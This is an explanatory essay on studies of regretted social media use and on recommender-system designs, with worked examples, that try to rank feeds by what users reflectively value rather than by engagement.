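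The two results are compatible if people don't mind a quick look at the feed after messaging a friend but do mind losing an hour. Guo's participants stated their intention before they started, whereas Ahmed's reported after the session both how much they had overrun and how much they regretted it. This difference probably matters, because someone annoyed with themselves would be likely to give a high answer to both of Ahmed's questions. Overrunning is still a better guide to regret than screen time, but its advantage may be smaller than 0.48 implies.

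YouTube had the lowest rate of regret among Cho's three social media apps but the highest average regret in the 2026 study (3.80 out of 7, compared with 3.61 for TikTok). Short videos may explain some of the difference. One of Cho's participants complained that YouTube videos "aren't that long these days", meaning five to ten minutes. One of Ahmed's had opened an app to look up something important and got caught in "reels and shorts". The samples were small and from different countries, and the studies measured regret differently, so they can't establish whether short videos are a cause.

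A platform that wanted to act on regret would have to predict it, as it predicts other survey answers. Ahmed and colleagues tried to predict, before a session began, whether a person would regret it more than usual for them, using information such as the time of day and recent phone use. For people the model had no data on, its predictions were barely better than chance (an AUC of 0.536, where guessing gives 0.5). With some of the person's own ratings to learn from, the AUC rose to 0.732. A platform could also use data from the session itself and might do better, but it would probably need to ask each user about regret several times.

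### Videos that volunteers reported

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, collected regrets about individual videos on a much larger scale. Between July 2020 and May 2021, volunteers in 91 countries used a browser extension to report 3,362 videos they regretted watching, according to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report*. YouTube had recommended the video in 71% of the reports.

That percentage means little without knowing how much of the volunteers' viewing came from recommendations. If that share was also 71%, they regretted recommended videos exactly as often as the others. A comparison of rates is more useful, and Daily Dot reported that volunteers were 40% more likely to regret recommended videos than ones they had searched for. If all the other reports had come from searches, the two figures would imply that recommendations made up a share r of viewing, where

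r / (1 − r) = (0.71 / 0.29) / 1.4 ≈ 1.75

which gives r ≈ 64%. Recommendations would then have caused more than their share of regret, but by a much smaller margin than "71%" suggests.

Even the comparison of rates depends on who chose to report and what they thought worth reporting. Of the 37,380 people who installed the extension, only 1,662 (4.4%) sent Mozilla reports. The others may have watched nothing they regretted, or regretted something without reporting it. Mozilla recruited through advertisements shown only on desktop computers, according to its campaign's entry for the Shorty Awards, so it will have missed many people who watch on their phones. People willing to install a tool for investigating YouTube's recommendations may already distrust them. Someone who searches for a video and hates it may blame themselves instead of YouTube and not report it.

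A self-selected sample like this can't show how common regret is, but a single report is enough to establish that YouTube recommended a particular video. Research assistants from the University of Exeter checked the reported videos against YouTube's rules and found some that broke them, which holds whether or not the volunteers were typical users.

The regret the volunteers reported also differed in kind from the regret in the phone studies. They complained most often about misinformation, violent or graphic content, hate speech and spam. A student who regretted watching harmless comedy clips before an exam would have had little reason to file a report.

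### Choices instead of answers

People can say in a survey that they regret something without having to act on it, so economists have looked for choices that only make sense if people are unhappy with their own use. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) ran a randomised experiment in which they paid some people to use social media less for a while. Those people kept using it less after the payments ended, which suggests that use is habit-forming. Letting people set limits on their future screen time also substantially reduced use. Someone with no self-control problem wouldn't need such a limit, because they could stop when they had had enough.

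To work out how much of all social media use comes from self-control problems, the economists needed a model, because giving in today also makes people want more tomorrow. A much simpler version than theirs, with invented numbers, shows the effect:

today's minutes = 60 + temptation + 0.4 × yesterday's minutes

With 15 minutes of temptation a day, use settles at 75 / 0.6 = 125 minutes. Without temptation, it settles at 60 / 0.6 = 100 minutes. So 15 minutes of temptation cause 25 minutes of use, a fifth of the total. Allcott and colleagues estimate the share at 31% from their own data. For someone who spends two hours a day on social media, that would be about 37 minutes.

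The 31% figure estimates how much less people would use social media if they had no self-control problems. It is not the share of users who are addicted, or the share of their minutes that people would say they regret. The estimate treats what people plan in advance as what they really want. Anyone using a model of temptation has to defend that assumption, since a person making plans on Monday may underestimate how much they will need to relax on Friday. Participants' own accounts partly support the estimate. According to SIEPR's *Hooked on your smartphone?*, they said that with the payments and limits they were less likely to lose sleep or to use their phones to procrastinate. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), still attributes about a third of use to addiction and recommends that policymakers consider helping people act on their long-run preferences.

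A screen-time limit helps only people who would be better off using a platform less while everyone else carries on. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied a problem that nobody can solve alone. Suppose Mia's friends are all on Instagram, and these are her (invented) values for three situations:

| Situation | Value to Mia |
|---|---|
| Mia and her friends all use Instagram | −$10 |
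| Only Mia leaves | −$60 |
| Everyone leaves | $0 |

Mia would want at least $50 to leave Instagram by herself, but she would pay up to $10 for everyone to leave. The standard measure of consumer welfare is the amount people would need to be paid to give something up while others keep it, so Instagram would be valued at $50 for her. That measure counts her fear of being left out as a benefit of Instagram, even though Instagram's popularity causes that fear.

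Bursztyn and colleagues measured the value of TikTok and Instagram in experiments with college students, with money at stake. Both platforms had positive value by the standard measure but negative value once the researchers included the harm to people who don't use them. A large share of each platform's active users preferred that it not exist.

The valuations of a world without Instagram rely more on imagination, because researchers can easily pay one student to leave the platform for a month but would struggle to make everyone leave. Students may also depend on these apps for their social lives more than other adults do. Still, the experiment exposes a limit of regret surveys, which is that regret compares what a person did with what they could have done alone. A student whose only alternative to using Instagram one evening was being left out could honestly say she didn't regret using it.

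### Problematic use at Facebook

Facebook has studied regretted use mainly as a habit. *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (Cheng, Burke and Davis, 2019), written by three Facebook employees, matched a survey of 20,000 users with records of their activity on the site. It counted use as problematic if people reported both a negative effect on their lives, such as on sleep or work, and a lack of control. These people were more likely to be young, male and going through a major life event.

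They also spent more time on Facebook, particularly at night, according to slides by Cheng (2019). But they spent a smaller share of that time on the News Feed and a larger share on people's profiles, and they messaged friends more often. In the phone studies, messaging was among the activities people regretted least and scrolling through feeds among those they regretted most. These findings can both be true because the studies measure different things. Someone who has just been through a divorce may not regret any single message or look at an old friend's profile but still feel that Facebook takes up too much of their nights, and a feed with fewer regretted videos might not help them much.

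People who reported problematic use were more likely to deactivate their accounts, perhaps to manage their time. Someone who leaves for a month to regain control looks the same in retention figures as someone who leaves out of boredom.

### "Unregretted user-minutes" at X

Elon Musk has gone further than other platform owners, at least in words, in making it a public goal to reduce regret. After buying Twitter, he promised to optimise "unregretted user-minutes" and called this the metric that matters most. Writing for the watchdog Media Matters, Gogarty and Seavey (2023) noted in *Elon Musk promised to “optimize unregretted user-minutes” on Twitter* that it was unclear what the metric was or how the company measured it.

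A definition would need more than a survey. Suppose someone plans to spend ten minutes on X, stays for forty and regrets it. X could subtract all forty minutes or only the extra thirty. The choice could matter a lot, because in 60% of the sessions Cho's participants regretted, they regretted only part of the session.

X doesn't appear to have published a method for measuring regretted use or any results, but it has published total user time in seconds. Fortune (2024) called this metric odd and hard to compare with other platforms' figures. X later reported 364 billion user-seconds a day, which Social Media Today calculated as about 24 minutes for each of its 250 million daily users, less than the 30 minutes X had earlier claimed. Neither number excludes regretted time, and X still ranks posts by predicted engagement. By contrast, YouTube's "valued watchtime" at least has a published definition,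 based on viewers' ratings.

### Guilt, memory and useful distractions

People may say they regret their phone use because they have heard that they should. In published notes on its own research, *Measurement Strategy for Problematic Use* (2021), Facebook warned that answers may reflect "a combination of personal experiences and cultural norms or expectations". Facebook had an interest in that explanation, but some evidence supports it. Cheng and colleagues found that people who reported problematic use were more likely to have seen content about phone or social media addiction. That content may have led them to see their use as a problem, or they may have looked for the content because they already had a problem.

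But regret doesn't seem to be only general guilt about phones, which should be fairly constant for each person. In Ahmed's study, stable differences between people accounted for only about 20% of the variation in regret. Some of the rest is noise, but people regretted sessions between midnight and 10 am about 0.3 points more than other sessions, even after the researchers allowed for length, as one would expect if they were comparing the session with sleep. The paper also reports higher regret after using work apps, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. The limits in Allcott's study are stronger evidence, because people who only wanted to sound responsible wouldn't have to reduce their use.

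Surveys could also ask people what they would rather have done. Terzimehić and Aragon-Hahner (2022) used a questionnaire to find out which everyday activities people would have preferred to the phone use they regretted. An answer such as "I wanted to ring my sister" is more convincing than a general feeling of having wasted time, and it would be more useful to a designer.

Memory is a bigger problem for questions about habits than for questions about the last session. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) compared TikTok users' estimates of their time on the app with their records. About 60% were roughly right, and almost everyone else overestimated. If regret depends on how long people think they spent, some of them regret more time than they actually spent. For single sessions, Ahmed and colleagues gave people up to an hour to answer and found no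 link between regret and how long they took. Guo and colleagues waited until the evening to ask because they thought people needed time to compare a session with the alternatives. They showed participants screenshots as reminders, and a platform could use its viewing history the same way.

It is harder to deal with use that people regret or dismiss but also benefit from. Some of Lukoff's participants described "micro escapes", using their phones to get away from a bad moment. A customer service worker scrolled to stay calm after a customer swore at them. A parent of three played games in the kitchen because they couldn't leave the room every time things got hectic. They didn't find the phone use itself meaningful, but they valued the relief. Others used their phones to escape boredom or tiredness and said it didn't help.

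Meaning and regret were only weakly correlated in Ahmed's study (−0.18), so each accounted for about 3% of the variation in the other. Many sessions must have been pointless without causing much regret, or worthwhile but too long. Cheng and colleagues found the same mixture in people's habits, with those who reported problematic use rating Facebook as more valuable to them than other users did. A platform that asked only about regret might conclude that these people would be better off without it, and one that asked only about value would conclude that they were its happiest users. Asking both questions would identify people who want to keep using Facebook but need help using it less.

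## Models that infer what users endorse from what they do

Asking people what they regret takes time, and Ahmed's model predicted regret reasonably well only for people who had already rated some of their own sessions. Platforms record behaviour in every session, so several groups of researchers have tried to work out mathematically what that behaviour could reveal about the use people endorse. Their models all describe a user who doesn't always do what they want.

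### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of crisps that a guest has nearly finished. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that the host will put the bowl out of reach, and the host can't tell which from the nearly empty bowl alone. If the bowl held salad, refilling it would be a safe choice.

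The model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self ("system 1" and "system 2" in the paper), and treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. The user goes through a feed one item at a time, and four numbers determine what happens:

- **v**, the value: the average benefit of an item while the reflective self is still interested
- **W**, the outside option: what the person would gain by spending that time on something else
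- **q**, the span: the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants another
- **p**, the "moreishness": the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which moves on to the next item before the reflective self can decide

At first the reflective self wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. Then the reflective self has had enough, but it can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them wastes W. Adding the two phases gives

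session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self doesn't open the app if the net value would be negative. The platform in this model aims to make its users happy, but it can observe only how long their sessions last.

### Junk food and salad

Suppose that v is 2 and W is 1, and that a platform tests two changes to its feed. One makes the items more moreish, and the other makes them interesting for longer:

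| Feed | p | q | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.80 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| "Junk food" change | 0.75 | 0.80 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| "Salad" change | 0.50 | 0.86 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 6 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from six items to eight. The first halves the net value to the user and the second raises it by 50%, but an A/B test that measured only session length would score them equally.

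If the platform keeps making the first feed more moreish, sessions grow to ten items by the time p reaches 0.83. The user's net value is then zero, and any further increase in p makes the user quit, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the feed with the longest sessions always gives the user zero net value.

Their main result, for the general case, is that if the content that maximises engagement differs from the content that maximises net value, the first must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value per item. The second possibility can occur without any impulsiveness. Someone fixing a tap might need five short videos with a net value of 1 each, for a total of 5. If the platform offers ten padded ones with a net value of 0.3 each, the session doubles and the total falls to 3. If no content is very moreish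 and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement reduces the net value users get only slightly.

Moreishness isn't always bad, since funny videos may be both more enjoyable and harder to stop watching. Suppose v rises from 2 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 1, with q still at 0.8. Net value is then highest when p is about 0.55, where people still watch 1.2 items more than they wanted. A platform that tried to eliminate all regretted use would make these users worse off.

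### Using a small survey to tell the cases apart

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out which kind of content a platform has, then relying on engagement data where it agrees with the survey results. In the example above, the platform would ask a sample of users in each version how happy they were with their session. Satisfaction would fall with the first change and rise with the second. The platform needs only an average for each version, which takes far fewer answers than a model that predicts ratings for every video.

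A survey could ask more directly how much people had wanted to watch. With the junk food change, they would say five items, while the platform's records would show eight. The three extra items equal p/(1 − p), so p is 0.75. With the salad change, the gap would be only one item.

Another proposal is to compare short and long sessions on the same feed, but this comparison is easier to misread. On the junk food feed above, the formulas give an average net value of 1 for sessions of one item, about 2 for sessions of ten, and about 10 for sessions of thirty. Long sessions have a higher average value because they are more likely to be ones in which the person stayed interested. A platform could therefore find that its longest sessions were its most satisfying even if it had halved the average value by making the feed more moreish.

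These methods treat a survey answer as a noisy measure of the session's value. The peak-end rule could bias the answers, and a larger sample wouldn't correct that. Behaviour can provide a check on the answers. If many people leave as soon as a reminder suggests a break, they were probably staying on impulse. If autoplay lengthens sessions of celebrity gossip much more than sessions of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

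The paper is theoretical and includes no data. Field estimates of self-control problems support the basic idea that people use social media more than they want to, but don't test the formulas. The model also assumes that people correctly judge whether a visit is worthwhile on average, and that what they watch today doesn't create a habit for tomorrow.

Later papers make different assumptions about which behaviour to trust. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behavioural data mostly reflect fast, emotional reactions, especially when there is a lot of it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) examines how far ahead users must look to steer the algorithm towards their own interests, for instance by turning down a tempting video now to get better suggestions later. It assumes that a user's reflective self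 decides whether to engage with a recommendation and the impulsive self decides for how long. If so, a click is better evidence of what someone wants than watch time, but YouTube's experience with misleading thumbnails suggests the opposite, at least for clickbait.

### Temptation and the alternatives to watching

Kleinberg's basic model fits a feed that plays one item after another. When people choose from a page of thumbnails, each additional thumbnail raises the chance that something will attract their impulsive self. If each thumbnail independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of ten will is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

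In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) study this kind of choice. One of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is nearly four hours long, as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The same person eventually saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was much less else to do.

In their model, every item has an enrichment value u, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation value v, which is its immediate pull. (This v is unrelated to Kleinberg's.) People choose whichever option has the highest score:

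choice score = λu + (1 − λ)v

A low λ means that temptation dominates. The options always include something outside the platform, such as sleep, work or another app. The paper's own examples are a user who would otherwise gamble online and a student who should be revising. With λ = 0.25 and invented values, they might look like this:

| Recommended video | u | v | Choice score | User who would otherwise gamble (u = −4, score 4.25) | User who would otherwise study (u = 9, score 4.5) |
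|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | Gambles: −4 | Studies: 9 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 5 | 5 | Watches: 5 | Watches: 5 |
| Cat clip | 1 | 9 | 7 | Watches: 1 | Watches: 1 |

The lecture has the highest enrichment, but it is a terrible recommendation for the gambler, who will ignore it. It is the best one for the student for the same reason. Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to recommend, in each round, the item with the highest expected enrichment after allowing for what the user will do if they turn it down:

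expected enrichment = P(accepts) × u(item) + P(declines) × average u(outside option)

If the platform doesn't know whether the user is the gambler or the student, it should recommend the lecture only when the chance that the user would otherwise study is above about 69%.

To estimate u and v, the platform compares choices with ratings. Both depend on u and v, but the model assumes that people give enrichment more weight when they rate than when they choose. Satisfaction surveys rely on much the same assumption. Suppose the weight on enrichment is 0.25 for choices and 0.75 for ratings, with the rest on temptation, and a clip scores 7 on choices and 3 on ratings. Only u = 1 and v = 9 fit both scores, so the clip is very tempting and offers little enrichment.

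The platform also needs an estimate of how enriching people's alternatives to it are on average, which Anwar and colleagues suggest getting from brief surveys. They assume that an alternative's enrichment is independent of its choice score, which is hard to reconcile with their formula, since enrichment is part of that score.

In simulations of 1,000 users, the new recommender did better than ranking by clicks, by ratings, by temptation or by enrichment alone. When the outside options were tempting but poor, ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings because it kept people away from something worse. So a platform that replaced clicks with satisfaction scores could leave some users worse off.

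The researchers also used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million real film ratings. It doesn't record which films people saw recommended and turned down, so they simulated those choices, using their own model to estimate how users would behave. They also assumed that temptation didn't affect the ratings. The test therefore shows that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, but not that real people behave that way.

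*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about offering people several items at once. It finds that ranking by engagement can lose much of the value users could get, but that a platform can recover most of it, while losing little engagement, by showing risky but potentially excellent items next to popular ones. However, people who are easily tempted may choose the popular items and never try the others.

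### What "see less often" reveals about a click

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) uses a rare but explicit action to infer what common ones mean. Twitter sent people notifications about tweets they might like, and people could click "See less often" on any they didn't want. The researchers assumed that nobody who valued a notification would do this. That makes the click an anchor, an action whose relation to value they fixed in advance.

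A simplified example with invented numbers shows how they use the anchor to interpret other actions. Suppose Twitter sends 10,000 notifications, and recipients value half of them.

1. To find out how often people open notifications they don't value, compare them with notifications sent at random, which the researchers assumed had no value to anyone. If people open 12% of the random ones, they will also open 12% of the 5,000 unvalued ones, or 600.
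2. If people open 2,000 notifications altogether, the other 1,400 must be valued. An opened notification therefore has a 70% chance of being valued.
3. Suppose people click "See less often" on 30 of the opened notifications. All 30 must be among the 600 unvalued ones, which gives a rate of 5%.
4. Suppose people reply to 500 of the tweets they open, and click "See less often" on two of those. At a rate of 5%, two clicks imply 40 unvalued tweets, so the other 460, or 92%, were valued.

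The fourth step works only if replying doesn't change how likely people are to click "See less often" on something they don't value. The first step matters because people often open a notification to see what it is before they reject it. Without this step, opening a notification seemed to be a sign that people didn't want it. In the version that included it, the estimated chance that someone valued a notification was 65% if they clicked on it inside the app, 77% if they watched a video and 93% if they replied.

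The model also captured combinations that a weighted sum would miss. A long stay on Twitter was strong evidence of value if the person had come from a notification on their phone's home screen (91%), but not if they were already in the app (64%).

Milli and colleagues fitted the model to three days of data from millions of users. They checked whether the estimates were in a sensible order, which is only one of five kinds of evidence they say such a measure needs. They left another, whether the estimates predict survey answers, for later work. Encouragingly, a similar use of explicit negative feedback at Facebook improved "worth your time" answers.

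The 93% for replies is less reassuring. The paper notes that people may reply to a tweet because it makes them angry. Someone who enjoys arguing every evening may never click "See less often" and still regret the time spent. The anchor therefore identifies only some of the notifications people wouldn't endorse, the ones they would turn away. The assumption about random notifications is also too strong, since a few must have been welcome. A later audit of Twitter's feed asked users directly what they thought of the tweets they saw.

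### Value inferred from return visits

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, all at Meta, look at when people return (2024). They assume that an impulsive session makes another visit more likely for a short time, while a valuable session does so for longer. Someone might reopen an app within the hour to see more gossip, but return days later because a recipe turned out well.

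They use a Hawkes process, a type of model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely (seismologists use it for aftershocks). If a session ended t days ago, it adds this much to the current rate of visits:

added rate = a₁b₁e^(−b₁t) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂t)

The first term is the impulsive effect and the second is the effect of value. Each a is the number of extra visits that the session causes in total, and each b is the speed at which the effect fades. The model requires b₁ to be larger than b₂. With the paper's simulated speeds of 4 and 1, and invented values for a, two sessions might compare like this:

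| Session | a₁ | a₂ | Added rate immediately | Added rate after two days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.014 |
| Cooking | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.054 |

Both sessions cause half an extra visit on average, so counting returns would not distinguish them. But the gossip session's effect is twice as large as the cooking session's at first, while the cooking session's is almost four times as large as the gossip session's two days later. The model uses many such patterns to estimate which features of the content produce the lasting effect for a given user, and then recommends content with those features.

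Agarwal and colleagues prove that the two effects can be separated in principle, as long as they fade at different speeds. They tested the method only on artificial data generated by the same model. In those tests, the estimates of what the user valued were very inaccurate when the two speeds were equal.

This is a serious problem if habit also brings people back. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addictive use, in which people may return regardless of their experience. If late-night scrolling builds a habit that lasts for months, the model will count the lasting effect as value and recommend more of the same. Allcott's evidence that social media use is habit-forming makes this a real concern. Agarwal and colleagues reply that long-term retention and value are positively correlated in existing studies, so their method should still be a better guide than engagement, on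 average.

The method also faces two practical obstacles. Its proof requires that what users see doesn't depend on when they visited before, but real feeds constantly adapt to recent activity. The method may also need a huge amount of data. One experiment used about a million sessions from a single simulated user, which would take a person who opened an app 20 times a day about 140 years to produce. The researchers suggest combining data from similar users, though that would obscure the individual differences the method is meant to find.

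A platform could also try to limit overuse without estimating the value of each item. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulate a recommender with two parts. One earns a reward when the user accepts a recommendation, and the other when the user avoids a long session. The simulated users act partly from habit and partly by planning. Users who found most content addictive usually ended up overusing the platform when the recommender only maximised engagement. In the first version of the two-part system, many users eventually left, which would give a company little reason to adopt it. When both parts learned from every interaction, more users settled into a balance between social media and other activities. The simulation defines in advance which states are healthy or harmful, but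 a real platform would have to learn this from its users.

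## Experiments on feeds ranked by something other than engagement

Researchers have tested most of the models in the previous section only on simulated users or old data. Other experiments have changed what real people see in their feeds and then asked them about it. These experiments often use a browser extension, a small program that can record or rearrange a web page before the user sees it. In most of these experiments, the new feed depends on how a classifier rates the posts, and only a few use anything users said they wanted.

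### Which tweets users wanted to see

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one in February 2023. For each of 806 American users recruited through an online panel, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then reviewed all of these tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the tweet was hostile to the author's opponents and how they now felt about each side.

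| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Readers' feelings about their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

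Users liked the tweets in Twitter's ranked feed very slightly better overall than those in the chronological feed, but they wanted the ranked feed's political tweets less. The extra time people spend on Twitter with the ranked feed is therefore poor evidence that they want the political tweets it shows them.

These are reactions to single tweets, and they may not last. But in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that over seven weeks in 2023, switching people from a chronological to a ranked feed increased their engagement and made their political opinions more conservative.

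A newer audit suggests one reason people engage with posts they don't want. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared 715 American users' values, such as tradition or caring for others, with those a language model identified in their feeds. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (an average correlation of 0.30). The values that X's ranking amplified tended to be ones users cared about less (−0.15), especially among Democrats.

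People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted much less well, and X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who replies to a post to object to it may therefore be shown more posts like it. The evidence on replies is limited, because they made up only 6.8% of the recorded actions, or about 65 replies if that share applies to all 961 actions in the analysis.

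### A timeline built from the answers

Milli and colleagues also used their survey to build a third timeline. Each person had rated about twenty different tweets. A tweet got 1 point if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want it. The ten highest-scoring tweets formed the new timeline, with ties broken at random. Someone who wanted eight of the tweets and was indifferent to five would get all eight plus two of the five.

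Compared with Twitter's ranking, this timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common in both timelines. For example, if a Democrat's feed contains two tweets attacking Republicans and two attacking Democrats, and the Democrat rejects only the tweets attacking Democrats, the feed has half as many attacks but all of them target Republicans.

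The small pool of tweets may explain some of this. Twitter's ranking had selected about half of them, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose from. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, readers saw much less hostility towards the other side and didn't see more tweets from their own. This fix is easy, but it adds the researchers' own goal to what users asked for.

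Nobody used the new timeline. The researchers worked out its effects from ratings people had already given, so they couldn't observe whether people would have read it for longer or got bored and left. They also had people's real answers about every tweet, but a feed based on predicted answers would probably change much less.

Other studies of stated preferences have similar limits. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment that reordered the posts in 141 people's X feeds by values they had endorsed in a questionnaire. Participants saw the result next to X's ranking and said which feed reflected a given value more. This tests whether they can see the difference, not whether they prefer the reordered feed. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young Americans designed feeds for imagined people. The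 study concludes that stated preferences are a promising complement to engagement, but participants didn't have to use the feeds they designed.

### Recommending what people would ideally read

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, ranked articles by predicted survey answers and had people read the recommended ones. They first asked 898 people to rate 52 news articles on two questions: "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" They then trained models to predict a new person's answers for ten of the articles from that person's reactions to the other 42. The model's first choice was among the person's real top three at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% for a random guess.

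In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants each got one recommended article. It was chosen by a model of what they would actually most want to read, by a model of what they would ideally most want to read, or at random. The two models often chose the same article, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom their choices differed. The "ideal" model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the "actual" model was more likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal.

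| Outcome | "Actual" recommendation | "Ideal" recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyment (1 to 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading (1 to 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Time well spent (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (1 to 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The ideal recommendations got nearly a quarter fewer clicks and were less fun to read, but people felt better off for having read them. The researchers didn't measure the effect on time spent. They also couldn't tell how many people would have closed the app, because participants who turned down the recommendation expected to get a random article instead.

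Everyone then had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it. On a real platform, people who don't click get no benefit from an article. If 1 on the scale means no benefit and the averages hold for people who click, then for every 100 people the ideal recommendations would produce 40 × 2.91 = 116 points of feeling better off, and the actual ones 52 × 2.20 = 114. The ideal recommendations' large advantage among readers would almost disappear when averaged over all users. For time well spent, the actual recommendations would score higher, 149 to 130.

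The researchers also picked the ten articles because people's actual and ideal ratings of them differed so much, and an ordinary feed would probably have fewer articles like that. People rated the finance tips before they could have saved any money with them.

### Five rankings over six months

The largest test on real feeds didn't use the user's own answers at all. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US presidential election. They randomly assigned 9,386 users to the platforms' normal ranking or one of five alternatives:

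| Ranking | What it did | Significant fall in polarisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | No |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and outrage | Yes (0.042) |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of the two parties | No |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value | No |
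| Add News | Inserted news from credible sources with varied politics | Yes (0.044) |

Across all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 points, about as much as it normally grows in two and a half years. The result is only just statistically significant, and polarisation was one of ten main outcomes. If the outcomes were independent and the rankings had no effect on any of them, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A real effect is more plausible because most of the rankings were meant to reduce polarisation and all five estimates were reductions.

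Active time fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by about 19 on X. Nobody knows why X differed, but the increase suggests that its normal ranking wasn't maximizing active time.

The new feeds did not make people happier with the platforms. The researchers asked people about the past two weeks, including whether they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a bad experience, or seen something "bad for the world". An index of all the answers worsened by 0.038 standard deviations, but because it combines good and bad experiences, it doesn't show which changed more. Most of the effect came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both added posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that more news about the other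 side may simply be "a downer", and says the team never properly tested the rankings on users beforehand.

The researchers found no significant change in general wellbeing, which they measured with five questions about things such as feeling cheerful and waking up rested. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, so the experiment could easily have missed a wellbeing effect as small as the one on polarisation. The researchers also found no effect on answers to short weekly questions inside the feeds, such as whether reading the platform that day had made people angry, sad or disgusted. This may be because few people answered them.

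### Less toxicity, with opposite results

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), a University of Warwick working paper, reports a much more worrying effect from a smaller experiment. For six weeks, an extension hid posts and comments on the same three platforms if a classifier predicted that at least a third of people would call them rude, disrespectful or likely to drive someone out of a discussion. This cut toxic content from 7.75% of what people saw to almost nothing.

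Among the 664 people in the main analysis, symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations compared with the control group. The share with at least moderate symptoms on either scale, which had been 31% at the start, rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar amount of randomly chosen content had no such effect, so hiding posts doesn't explain the result by itself. The effect was similar during the 2024 election campaign and in the summer of 2025.

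The filter also increased loneliness by 0.34 standard deviations. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think even a hostile post can tell people what their friends are arguing about and make them feel part of it. The pattern of harm supports this, as it was greater for people who saw more posts from personal acquaintances and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit. But the loneliness estimate comes from only about 171 people, so it may be too high.

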